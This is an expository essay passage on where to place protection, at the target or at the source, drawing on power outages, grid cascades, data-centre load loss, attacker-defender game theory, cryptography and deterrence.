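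Whether local storage is cheap therefore depends on how rare very long outages are. If the distribution of outage lengths has a thin tail, a few more hours of battery or diesel make the grid's reliability almost irrelevant. If the tail is heavy, each tenfold reduction in the risk of running out of power requires several times as much storage as the site already has, and an arrangement with the utility or a fuel supplier may be the better buy.

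### Backups that fail with the grid

The calculation assumes that the store is full when the cut begins and that the backup always starts. If a generator fails to start once in a hundred cuts, then at two cuts a year the site has 0.02 failures a year from this cause, and a bigger fuel tank won't prevent them. With a second generator that fails independently of the first, both fail in one cut in 10,000, or once in 5,000 years.

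That last figure is sensitive to events that cut the power and wreck both generators at once. If one cut in 1,000 comes from such an event, the site loses all power this way about once in 500 years, and a third generator in the same basement makes no difference.

Nuclear regulators faced this problem early, because a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and most cooling systems need power. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule on *station blackout*, the loss of both the grid and the on-site emergency generators. Each plant must be able to keep its core cool through a blackout of a specified length and then recover. The length depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the site is likely to lose grid power, and how long restoring it would probably take. The commission's guidance allows periods from two to sixteen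 hours.

The rule requires planning for a double failure and uses much the same quantities as the buffer calculation. It also has the same weakness, because a few hours is enough only if someone can restore power in that time.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the grid, and the plant's emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, the tsunami from the same earthquake flooded most of the generators and much of the switchgear that distributed their power. Some generators stayed dry but were useless without the switchgear. Five of the six reactors lost all alternating current, and several also lost their batteries. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down. Grid power did not reach the damaged units until about nine days after the earthquake.

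The plant had enough emergency generators, with about a dozen in working order. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 kept running, and the operators used it to save reactors 5 and 6. It survived because its cooling and position differed from those of the others, and such differences protect better against a flood than another identical machine would. Under Japanese design guidance, reviewers did not need to consider a long station blackout, because workers could be expected to repair the transmission lines or the emergency supply. This amounted to assuming a thin tail in the buffer calculation, meaning that very long outages were too unlikely to plan for.

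In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing all alternating-current power indefinitely. The plants rely first on installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally on equipment from two national depots, which can deliver within about a day. They arranged to last on their own equipment until outside help arrives, and none took control of its regional grid as a result of the order.

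### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A whole grid can also collapse without any storm or earthquake. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, summarizes the official investigation in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The 49 experts who took part found many interacting causes.

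According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the final sequence took 24 seconds. It began with the loss of 355 MW of generation in Granada. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, followed a second later by 928 MW across five provinces. Generators had been helping to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Each disconnection reduced this absorption, so the voltage rose and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had opened.

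The grid's own local defences failed in ways that the previous section's conditions would suggest. Spain had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators switched it by hand. Only about 58% of its capacity was in use a minute before the collapse, and operators could not switch on the rest in time. Automatic systems did disconnect customers, but that response is meant for a grid with too little generation. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

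The 2025 Iberian blackout did not significantly disturb the rest of the European grid, apart from a brief interruption in a small part of south-west France. The Canary and Balearic Islands, Ceuta and Melilla kept their power, as did Gibraltar, which has no connection to the European grid, according to *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, an encyclopaedia entry. Gibraltar's isolation protected it that day, but it also means that Gibraltar cannot draw on its neighbours when its own generators fail.

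Places with working backups carried on during the blackout. Hospitals ran on generators. When Spain's nuclear plants lost grid power, the four reactors then operating shut down automatically and emergency diesel generators took over. CSN (2026), the Spanish nuclear regulator, lists the actions at each plant in tables. But according to the encyclopaedia entry, three members of one family in Galicia died of carbon monoxide poisoning, probably from a faulty petrol generator at home.

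Eight hours of storage would have lasted until about 20:30 that day. Power Peak Digest reports that Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00 the next morning. Some regions waited up to 16 hours for power, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, though many customers got it back sooner. A site would lose power for 16 hours or more about once in 1,500 years under the exponential distribution above, and about once in 16 years under the exponent-1 power law.

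One blackout cannot establish either figure, but it shows why ordinary power cuts are a poor basis for estimating the length of long ones. Most cuts end when a crew replaces a fuse or repairs a line, while this one ended only after operators had restarted the grid.

### Networks that depend on each other

In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published an influential model in *Nature* of how failures spread between infrastructures. One of their motivating cases was a 2003 blackout in Italy, in which failing power stations disabled communication equipment and so disrupted the control of more power stations.

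The model has two networks with the same number of nodes. Each node in one depends on exactly one partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network. Removing some nodes disables their partners, which breaks up the second network and disables more nodes in the first. This repeats until the failures stop or no working nodes are left.

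For two random networks with an average of *k* links per node, let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage and *x* the share that still work at the end. Then

*x* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kx*))².

The bracket is the chance that a node has a link to the surviving cluster. It is squared because the node and its partner must both have such a link. For a single network, the bracket is not squared.

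With *k* = 4, a single random network has a large working cluster that shrinks gradually as nodes are lost, reaching zero at a loss of about 75%. The paired networks collapse abruptly when they lose about 39%. Just before that point, 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it, essentially none do. If real infrastructure behaved like this, a protector's grid could be working fairly well one day and fail completely the next, and local inspection would give no warning.

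Later work has weakened that inference considerably. In 2011 Seung-Woo Son, Peter Grassberger and Maya Paczuski confirmed the sudden collapse for random networks but found a gradual one when the nodes sit on a regular lattice, connect only to their neighbours and depend on partners at the same position. Real power lines and telephone exchanges also connect mostly to things nearby. Mert Korkali and colleagues (2017) compared this simple model with simulations that include how electricity flows and how operators use communications to limit a cascade. In all but the most extreme version, closer coupling between the power and communication networks made the system less vulnerable, the opposite of what the simple model predicts.

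The model also leaves out storage, which is the cheapest remedy. A node in the model fails as soon as its partner does, whereas a telephone exchange with four hours of battery can outlast most power cuts and help to restore power. The model is good evidence that mutual dependence *can* turn moderate damage into collapse, but it does not show that a hospital or a data centre has to control the networks it depends on.

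### When local protection disturbs the source

The protector can also affect the grid. A cluster of large data centres does so when it switches to its generators, although a single freezer switching to its generator makes no difference.

NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, reported in its January 2025 *Incident Review* that a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. Equipment at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, as it should, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

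About 1,500 MW of demand then left the grid, all of it from data centres. Their own equipment had switched them to backup power, and the utility had disconnected none of them. Batteries can cover a dip that short and return the load to the grid immediately, but many sites also had a control that typically switches them to their backup system after three dips within a minute and keeps them there until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 MW left at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

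Both rules were reasonable. The line's owner wanted to restore the line, and a data centre manager who sees three dips in a minute has grounds to suspect that worse will follow. Together, the rules caused a loss of demand that grid operators had not anticipated. When so much demand disappears, generation exceeds consumption, which raises the frequency, and lines become lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. The effects that evening were mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz against a normal 60, and operators lowered the voltage by removing equipment that supports it.

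A larger event followed two years later. According to PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service on 22 July 2026. Data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4%. Operators restored the balance between generation and demand within nine minutes, inside the 30-minute limit, and the grid suffered no significant harm.

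As in the Iberian cascade, equipment in the second wave disconnected because the voltage was too high, which raised the voltage further for everyone else. Each site's attempt to protect itself thus created a disturbance at the next. The locality argument assumes that a protector can only respond to what arrives at its boundary, but a large protector, or many that react in the same way, can also change what arrives.

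The remedy is for data centres to *ride through* brief faults, which means staying connected or reconnecting promptly. Regulators moved towards this in stages. NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the load losses, and said it had issued its first alert on large loads in September 2025. In May 2026, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) set out seven further actions for grid companies. The actions, which carried no penalties, included studying how much demand might disappear at once and working with data centres on ride-through.

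Regulators then introduced binding rules. The Texas utility regulator approved ride-through rules in July 2026 (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves 'ride-through' rules for data centers*). On 16 July, six days before the larger Virginia event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year. FERC's order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), explained that the risk needed more certainty than voluntary timelines could offer.

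NERC (2026) opened drafts for comment that cover modelling data, communication with operators, coordination of protective equipment and disturbance monitoring. They would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or above, according to Walton (2026) in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*. NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. PJM does not expect NERC's minimum ride-through requirements until 2027.

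These rules barely weaken a data centre's ability to protect itself. A site whose batteries can cover a 66-millisecond dip loses nothing by returning to the grid afterwards, unless the grid is about to fail. But under the rules, a data centre can no longer treat switching to backup as solely its own concern.

### Owning the power station

Some data centre companies have built their own generation. xAI, for example, ran gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis while it waited for a full grid connection. Companies often do this for speed, because they can sometimes install turbines faster than a utility can build lines, but it also gives the protector control over a supply that would otherwise come from far away. In June 2026 FERC directed grid operators to accommodate such arrangements, including generators on the customer's side of the meter.

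A company that generates its own power is practicing source control, but the gain in reliability is smaller than it looks. Suppose a site needs four turbines to carry its load and each is available 95% of the time, independently of the others. With one spare, the site is short of power for about 198 hours a year. With two spares it is short for about 20 hours, and with three for under 2. The grid in the buffer calculation fails for only four hours a year on average, so the company has to buy seven turbines to be more reliable than the grid. It also has to pay for all of its spare capacity itself, whereas a grid spreads that cost over many customers.

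A site with both its own power plant and a grid connection has much more reliable power. If the plant has one spare turbine, and the plant and grid fail independently, the site is without power for only about five minutes a year. But it still depends on the grid to take on its whole load with little notice, which is why NERC's May 2026 alert covers data centres that sit beside their own power stations.

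The turbines also need gas, which crosses the boundary by pipeline, separately from the grid. Pipelines have their own outages, some of which coincide with the grid's. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, cold shut down both gas wells and power stations, and power cuts then stopped equipment that supplied gas to other power stations.

### From power to fuel to spare parts

A backup generator replaces a need for electricity with a need for diesel. The diesel arrives by lorry from a depot whose pumps run on electricity. The generator also needs filters, injectors and a starter battery, and the factories that make them need power and parts of their own. If the protector could rely on a supply only by controlling everything it depends on, guarding a single freezer would require controlling much of the economy.

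Most of the supply chain matters very little, because the further back an interruption occurs, the more time there is to fix it. An interruption does damage only if it outlasts the stock on hand. If a freezer loses power, its contents are at risk within hours. A generator can run for days without fuel deliveries if its tank is full, and it may run for years without deliveries of new parts if the laboratory keeps a few spares.

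Under the worst distribution in the buffer calculation, 80 hours of diesel leaves 0.0125 failures a year. If lorries arrive before the tank is empty in nine of every ten power cuts longer than 80 hours, and keep coming until the grid returns, failures fall to 0.00125 a year. Without deliveries, reaching that rate would take a tank holding 800 hours of fuel. The laboratory gets this reduction from a delivery contract, without owning a lorry or a refinery.

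The nine in ten figure is doubtful because a flood that keeps the power off for four days may also close the roads, and every laboratory in the city may have a contract with the same depot. A second supplier on the other side of the river could be worth more than a better contract with the first. Parts with only one maker, or with very long delivery times, are another weak point. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive, so an organisation that depends on one needs a spare or an agreement to share one.

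Some of these dependencies are circular, which is harmless as long as someone keeps a reserve at one point in the circle and checks that it works. Power stations, for example, need electricity to start, and normally take it from the grid. After a total collapse, operators depend on *black start* units, which can start from a source of their own, such as a battery or a small diesel engine. They build islands of working grid around these units and then connect the islands. Spain had eight such islands running by 15:30 on the day of the blackout, according to Power Peak Digest, although some of the first attempts failed. Digital Substation describes mandatory tests of black start capability every three years as critical to preventing a repeat of the incident.

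The protector can therefore stop tracing its chain of supplies at the first link where stock, alternative suppliers or repair can be relied on to outlast an interruption. It does not need to control that link. The laboratory can leave the refinery alone because other people run it for their own reasons and will hurry to restore it when it stops. The local arrangement fails if no such people exist, if one event can stop every supplier for longer than the stocks last, or if the stocks must last indefinitely without resupply.

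## Random hazards and adaptive attackers

One simple rule, which suits many threats, is to absorb natural hazards at the target and deal with adversaries at their source. Storms don't adapt to defences, so a wall that held last year will probably hold against a similar storm next year, whereas a thief who finds the door locked may try a window. However, some natural shocks are too large for any wall, and some local defences hold even against opponents who know exactly how they work.

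### How long noise takes to break out

Everyday variation often lacks the firm upper limit that the one-variable model assumed. A chamber's temperature drifts a little whenever the room warms or the compressor switches on, and a long enough run of changes in one direction will eventually take it out of tolerance, though this may take anywhere from a day to a thousand years.

Physicists picture such a region as a particle in a valley. The height of the ground at position *x* is the potential, *V*(*x*). The particle slides downhill at a speed equal to the slope, while noise of strength σ shakes it:

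d*x* = −*V*′(*x*) d*t* + σ d*Z*

Here *Z* is Brownian motion, the combined effect of countless tiny independent pushes. If the lowest pass out of the valley is Δ*V* above the valley floor, the average time to escape is about

*C* · exp(2Δ*V*/σ²),

where *C* depends on how sharply the ground curves at the floor and at the pass. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, traces the formula from the chemists van 't Hoff and Arrhenius to Henry Eyring and Hendrik Kramers, who worked out *C*. A full proof for valleys in several dimensions came only in 2004.

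The exponent dominates everything else. Raising it from 5 to 10 multiplies the escape time by e^5, or about 148, and raising it to 15 does so again. Suppose, for illustration, that a chamber loses deviations at a rate of 10% an hour, fails at 10 degrees, and receives noise with σ² = 2. The exponent is then 5, and the chamber lasts 28 days on average. Halving σ², which takes pushes only 29% smaller, raises the exponent to 10 and the average to seven and a half years. Cutting σ² to a third of its first value gives nearly 900 years. (The first improvement is a factor of about 99 and not 148, because this chamber fails at a line on a slope instead of at a rounded pass, and *C* then shrinks along with the noise.)

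The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell explained the exponential around 1970. In their theory, every path out of the valley has an action, which measures how hard the noise must push to keep the particle on that path. Sliding downhill has zero action. The path out with the smallest action climbs at the speed at which the particle would otherwise slide back, and its action is 2Δ*V*. The chance of escape in any fixed stretch of time is therefore about exp(−2Δ*V*/σ²). Each stretch is a fresh attempt, as Berglund puts it, so the average number of attempts needed to escape is one divided by that chance.

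Escapes also concentrate at the lowest pass as the noise gets weaker, so raising the rim anywhere else adds almost no protection. Given time, even random noise causes an escape at this weak point. A chamber that has survived for ten years is no closer to failing than it was at the start.

All of this assumes that the noise is weak compared with the barrier, that the pushes are small and independent, and that the valley keeps its shape. A worn compressor lowers the barrier, and a power cut can remove most of it.

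### When one shock is enough

Large, rare shocks break the exponential. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, added jumps to the noise, with sizes that follow a power law with exponent α between 0 and 2. If the noise has scale ε and the edges of the safe region lie at distances *a* and *b* from its centre, the average exit time is about

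(α/ε^α) · 1/(1/*a*^α + 1/*b*^α).

The formula contains the distances to the edges but not the height of the barrier, because a single jump can cross the slope without climbing it. A stronger compressor, which steepens the valley, therefore makes almost no difference. Reducing the noise helps, but far less than it does when the noise is Brownian. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich studied the problem because of a physicist's analysis of Greenland ice cores, which pointed to an α of about 1.75 for past swings in climate. With that value, halving σ multiplies the exit time by 3.4. Under Brownian noise, halving σ would raise an exponent from 5 to 20 and multiply the exit time by more than three million.

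The jumps that end these long waits are larger than the tolerance, so a wall that reduces the largest jump can help much more than better correction. *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (Wang and Rhee, 2026) studies systems in which the size of each jump is capped. If the region always pulls back towards its centre, the number of jumps needed to escape is the distance to the edge divided by the cap, rounded up. The exit time rises in a step each time that number increases and hardly changes in between.

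A chamber that tolerates a deviation of 10 degrees and loses a tenth of any deviation each hour shows why. Suppose that something warms it by 12 degrees about once a year, at unpredictable times, so it fails about once a year. Insulation that reduces the shock to 10.5 degrees doesn't prevent these failures, but if the insulation halves the shock to 6 degrees, the chamber fails only when two shocks arrive within about four hours of each other, which happens roughly once in 2,300 years.

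Local absorption therefore works very well against natural hazards that consist of many small shocks, or whose largest shock a wall can reduce to a level the target can tolerate, but it works poorly against an asteroid or a tsunami higher than the sea wall.

### Four entrances

Suppose a building has four entrances, and an attempt to break in succeeds 1% of the time at three of them and 30% of the time at the fourth. A hazard that strikes one entrance at random gets through with probability (1% + 1% + 1% + 30%)/4, or 8.25%. An attacker who knows which entrance is weakest chooses it and gets in 30% of the time.

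| Change to the building | Random hit succeeds | Chosen hit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.25% | 30% |
| One strong entrance goes from 0.01 to 0.001 | 8.03% | 30% |
| The weak entrance goes from 0.30 to 0.05 | 2% | 5% |
| The weak entrance goes from 0.30 to 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| The weak entrance goes from 0.30 to 0.001 | 0.78% | 1% |

Under both threats, the weak entrance is the first one worth paying to improve, since it also accounts for 91% of the random break-ins. A better lock on a strong entrance helps a little against random hits but not against the attacker. Once all four entrances are equally strong, the owner has to improve every one of them to make the attacker's task any harder.

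The attacker's advantage comes from knowing which entrance is weak. Someone who cannot tell the entrances apart does no better than chance, so reconnaissance adds almost 22 percentage points to the probability of success here. Repetition adds even more. If failure carries no penalty, three tries at the weak entrance succeed 66% of the time. With a success probability of 0.01 at every entrance, an attacker still has a 50% chance of getting in after 69 tries. Storms also recur, but not more often because earlier ones went unnoticed, while an undetected attacker could make all 69 tries in one night.

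### Attackers who watch the defence

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) uses game theory to study how a defender should divide resources among several locations when an attacker sees the defences and then strikes one location. Spending on location *i* lowers *p_i*, the probability that an attack there succeeds, with diminishing returns and never to zero. The attacker places a value *a_i* on each location and chooses the one with the largest *a_i* × *p_i*. The defender knows only the possible values of each *a_i* and their probabilities.

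Because the attacker compares locations, strengthening one makes an attack on the others more likely. Bier (2005), in a summary also called *Choosing What to Protect*, points out that a location can therefore be too secure. Suppose a break-in would cause a loss of 1 at a storeroom and 10 at a laboratory, and that nobody can reduce the laboratory's breach probability below 0.30. Suppose also that the values the attacker places on the two locations are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the storeroom's breach probability is also 0.30, the attacker chooses each location half the time, and the owner of both expects to lose 1.65. Reducing the storeroom's probability to 0.01 sends 98% of attacks to the laboratory and raises the expected loss to 2.95, even if the improvement is free.

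For someone who guards only the storeroom, the door works well in this model, cutting the storeroom's chance of a successful attack from 15% to about 0.02%. But Bier shows that when each location has its own owner, part of what each owner buys is the diversion of attacks to the neighbours. The result is a "security race" in which the owners together spend more than a single owner of all the locations would.

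If a defender has *N* locations that look alike, each faces an attack with probability 1/*N*, while the cost of defending each stays the same. For large enough *N*, none of them is worth defending. Bier concludes that a defender with very many locations should either concentrate on a few exceptional targets or make attacking less worthwhile in general.

This is a large part of the case for acting upstream against adversaries, and it applies more to governments with thousands of bridges than to the owner of one vault. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses four settings, including one where the defender can spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site at once if they succeed. A measure that stops half of all attackers before they pick a target does as much for 1,000 sites as halving the breach probability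 at each one. A government responsible for all 1,000 should therefore buy it if it costs less than 1,000 local improvements, while the owner of one site should buy it only if it costs less than a single local improvement.

Bier and her co-authors also found that their defender prefers to announce its defences, because moving first in full view can steer the attacker towards less damaging targets. Bier lists several exceptions. An airline that cannot put a marshal on every flight gains by hiding which flights have one. Decoy computers work only if intruders believe they are real, and some hackers prefer well-defended systems because of the challenge. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, analysed another drawback of visible spending, which arises when the defender knows which site is weak and the attacker doesn't. Extra guards there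 would reduce the damage from an attack, but may also reveal the weakness to the attacker.

### How hard the attacker tries

In the models above, the attacker chooses a place. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose an amount of effort as well, and made the defender pay for protection against both attacks and natural disasters. Each side knows the other's aims and costs. In their main example, with attacker effort *a*, defensive spending *d* and built-in security *c*, an attack causes damage with probability

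*a* / (10(*a* + *d* + *c*)).

If a successful attack is worth *u* units of effort to the attacker, the attacker's best effort is √(*u*(*d* + *c*)/10) − *d* − *c*, or zero if that is negative. The table uses *c* = 1 and *u* = 160, chosen to give round numbers.

| Defensive spending | Attacker's effort | Chance of damage | Chance if effort had stayed at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
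| 3 | 4 | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 15 | 0 | 0% | 1.6% |

A determined attacker responds to the first three units of defence by increasing effort, to make up for the lower chance of success. This offsets part of the benefit of defence, though in this example the chance of damage still falls with each added unit. After the third unit, each further unit reduces the attacker's effort, and at 15 units the attacker gives up. With *c* = 1, a less motivated attacker, who values success at between 10 and 40, reduces effort from the first unit of defence, and one who values it at 10 or less never attacks.

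Because attackers adapt to defenses, a defender who estimates the benefit of a wall from past attacks, as an engineer might from past floods, will overestimate the benefit of a small wall and underestimate that of a large one. Floods do not react to walls, so the benefit of flood protection depends only on the flood and the wall.

Deterrence also depends on the order of moves. If the two sides choose without seeing each other's decisions, defences cannot deter attack completely, because a defender who expected no attack would spend nothing. A defender who builds first, in view of the attacker, may be able to deter the attack entirely, but deterring a very determined attacker may cost more than it saves.

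When Zhuang and Bier added to their model a second target that the attacker valued much more, the defender stopped protecting the first target against terrorism and protected it against natural disaster instead. They argue that hardening targets against attack becomes less worthwhile as the number of targets grows, which favours protection against disasters. They exempt intelligence and border security from this conclusion. They offer the model for its qualitative lessons because its quantities are hard to estimate in practice.

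These results partly support the simple rule for a defender with many similar targets. With a single target, local defence can reduce the attacker's effort to zero.

### Where deflected attacks go

Criminals who meet a stronger defence often don't go elsewhere, although the games predict that attackers will. In 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention (measures such as locks, gates and lighting that make particular crimes harder), criminologists found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. They found the opposite effect, in which crime also falls in places that received no new protection, in 27%. Where crime did move, the increase was usually smaller than the original reduction.

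One explanation is that moving takes effort. The European Crime Prevention Network's *Mythbuster* (2022) notes that when a burglar's usual streets get better locks or gated alleys, he has to find transport and spend time learning a new area, and that many burglars lack the determination. In the games, this would mean that the second-best target may not be worth the effort of reaching it.

Terrorist groups seem to switch targets and tactics more readily than burglars, who may know only one neighbourhood. A group can pursue a political aim in many places. Hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors in the 1970s, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. As governments fortified official and military sites, terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more often.

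The crime figures probably miss some displacement, because researchers mostly look in nearby streets and at similar offences. But if an attack moves elsewhere, local protection has still worked for the owner of the hardened target. Displacement counts against it only for someone responsible for all the places the attacker might go next.

### Defence that outgrows the attack

Defenders can protect a target from an adaptive attacker without acting at the source, and cryptography is the best example. A secret key of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years on average to find a 128-bit key.

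A defender can make an encryption key much harder to guess with relatively little extra computation. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used symmetric cipher, encrypts data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key therefore requires roughly 40% more computation, but it multiplies the work of trying every key by 2^128.

The attacker in this case has every freedom that made the four entrances dangerous. Designers of ciphers assume that the opponent knows the whole method except the key, can study it for decades and can guess as often as the available computers allow. Many attackers can also practise on messages of their own choosing. The user of a good cipher doesn't know who the attackers are and doesn't need to weaken or deter them, because the defence consists entirely of arithmetic at the two ends of the message.

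However, a cipher blocks only one route of attack. A thief who cannot break it may steal the key, exploit a software bug or bribe someone with access.

The doubling also assumes that nobody knows a better method than trying every key. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a better method against HAWK, a digital signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate in a US government competition for signatures that withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography.

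HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could use it in an attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found efficiently until the model found one. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, this reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

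The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, but the work an attacker needs still grows exponentially with key size, so larger versions remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but remove much of what made HAWK attractive. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition. No one had deployed it, so no working system became unsafe.

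SIKE, an earlier candidate in the same standardisation effort, fared worse. Researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop, and making the key modestly longer did not fix the weakness.

A mathematical shortcut resembles the single large jump in the exit-time models. It arrives without warning and weakens every key of that type at once, even those with extra bits added as a margin. Protectors can still prepare for it locally. AES, for example, has extra rounds in reserve. Anthropic reported that the same model sped up an attack on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, but the full cipher was unaffected. A system can also require two signatures based on different mathematical problems, so that a forger has to break both, just as a plant can keep generators with different cooling. An organisation that can replace an algorithm quickly is also exposed for less time.

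Finding a shortcut now costs $100,000, so many more attackers and defenders can afford to look, including people who would not publish what they found. Through public review, HAWK's designers learned of the weakness before anyone relied on the scheme.

### Changing what an attack is worth

Deterrence acts on the source without controlling it. The attacker remains free to attack, but has less reason to. If success is worth *b*, an attempt costs *c*, and the attacker faces a penalty *F* with probability *q*, an attack pays only when

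*p* × *b* > *c* + *q* × *F*.

If *b* = 100 and *c* = 5, and there is no penalty, an attacker at the weak entrance from the earlier example (*p* = 0.30) expects to gain 30 for an outlay of 5. Strengthening the entrance so that *p* falls to 0.04 reduces the expected gain to 4, which is less than the outlay, so the attacker stays away even though the entrance would still give way once in 25 attempts. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, and it is a side effect of local defence. Deterrence by punishment leaves the entrance unchanged and adds a penalty. A 50% chance of a penalty worth 60 raises the attacker's expected cost to 35, which is more than the expected gain of 30. But punishment requires someone to identify the attacker and be able to reach them.

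Catching attackers also limits how often they can retry. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 20% chance of capture, and the attacker otherwise tries again. The attacker then has a 4.8% chance of succeeding before being caught, whereas an attacker who faced no risk of capture and kept trying would eventually succeed.

Bier adds deterrence to the model of many locations by giving the attacker an *opportunity cost*, the value of whatever the attacker gives up by attacking. Fear of retaliation can raise this cost, as can foreign aid that would stop after an attack. When the opportunity cost is low, raising it makes walls more valuable, because a slightly stronger wall may now be enough to deter the attacker. Once it is high, though, attacks are so unlikely that walls are hardly worth building. Bier gives the example of allied countries, which spend little on defending themselves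 against each other.

Experts disagree about whether deterrence works against terrorists. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager, 2024) quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who saw limited value in deterrence for counterterrorism, and George W. Bush's US National Security Strategy, which ruled out "traditional concepts of deterrence". These doubts are most justified for deterrence by punishment, because a person who intends to die in an attack has little to fear from prison, and a group without territory gives a retaliating state little to aim at. But the people who finance and plan attacks usually want to live. Deterrence by denial does not depend on fear of punishment, since someone willing to die for a successful attack may still be unwilling to die for a failed one. Neither kind of deterrence works on an attacker who misjudges the odds or enjoys the attempt for its own sake.

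Defense further upstream means reducing the number or capability of attackers. In *Ecology of Terror Defense* (2003), Keohane and Zeckhauser compare terrorist capacity to a stock of pollution. A government can reduce the existing stock or slow the flow that adds to it. The comparison helps explain why a government should pay for this rather than individual targets. A smaller stock benefits every potential target, so each one gets only a small share of the benefit from its own contribution and has a reason to leave the work to others. A government responsible for all the targets has more reason to do it.

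### A better dividing line

Whether a threat is natural or hostile is a rough guide to where to act. The *cost ratio*, which compares the protector's cost of adding a unit of defence with the attacker's cost of overcoming it, is more informative. If attackers can choose where to strike, the defence's weakest point matters rather than its average strength, and if they can keep retrying, a small chance of success per attempt can become a large one overall. The size of the largest shock determines whether local defence can work at all.

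| Threat | What more local defence buys | Choice and retries | Largest shock | Where to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday temperature noise | Exponentially longer life | None | Within tolerance | At the target |
| Tsunami at a low-lying plant | Little, until the wall is high enough | None | Far beyond tolerance | Move or diversify the equipment |
| Guessing a cipher's key | Double the attacker's work per bit | Practically unlimited | A mathematical shortcut | At the target, with a replacement ready |
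| Guessing a bank card's PIN | Ten times as many guesses per digit | Three tries | One account | At the target |
| Armed group with thousands of possible targets | Safety for one site at a time | Wide choice of sites | Loss of a whole site | Partly at the source |

The cipher has too many possible keys to guess, so it needs no limit on attempts. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, which any computer could try in an instant, but a card that locks after three wrong guesses gives a thief only a 0.03% chance of guessing it. A protector with a bad cost ratio can therefore often compensate by limiting retries, which is usually possible at the target.

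The armed group is the hardest case for local defence. Walls for each additional site cost about as much as those for the last, the attackers can inspect many sites before choosing one, and a single successful attack may destroy it. Even so, a visible wall and a quick police response may be enough for the owner of a single site, because they may send the group elsewhere, but the government responsible for all the sites still has to deal with the group.

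## Occupants and maintainers who cannot be shut out

A lock can protect a laboratory freezer from outsiders, but not from the people who need access to it. Researchers open it to fetch samples, technicians replace its parts, and the laboratory that owns it may decide to store something else in it. Each of them can ruin the contents, often with the same key, panel or button that they need for their ordinary work. A barrier that blocked this access would prevent the work as well as the harm.

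Turning people away can also cause losses. Suppose that a freezer with *k* service visits a year fails from wear 0.2/(1 + *k*) times a year, losing its contents each time, and that each visit has a 1% chance of a botched repair that also ruins the contents. With no visits, the laboratory loses the contents once in five years on average. Three or four visits reduce the total to 0.08 losses a year, but twelve raise it to about 0.135. The best schedule still includes some botched repairs, because avoiding all of them would mean leaving worn parts in place.

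### Error, malice and a change of purpose

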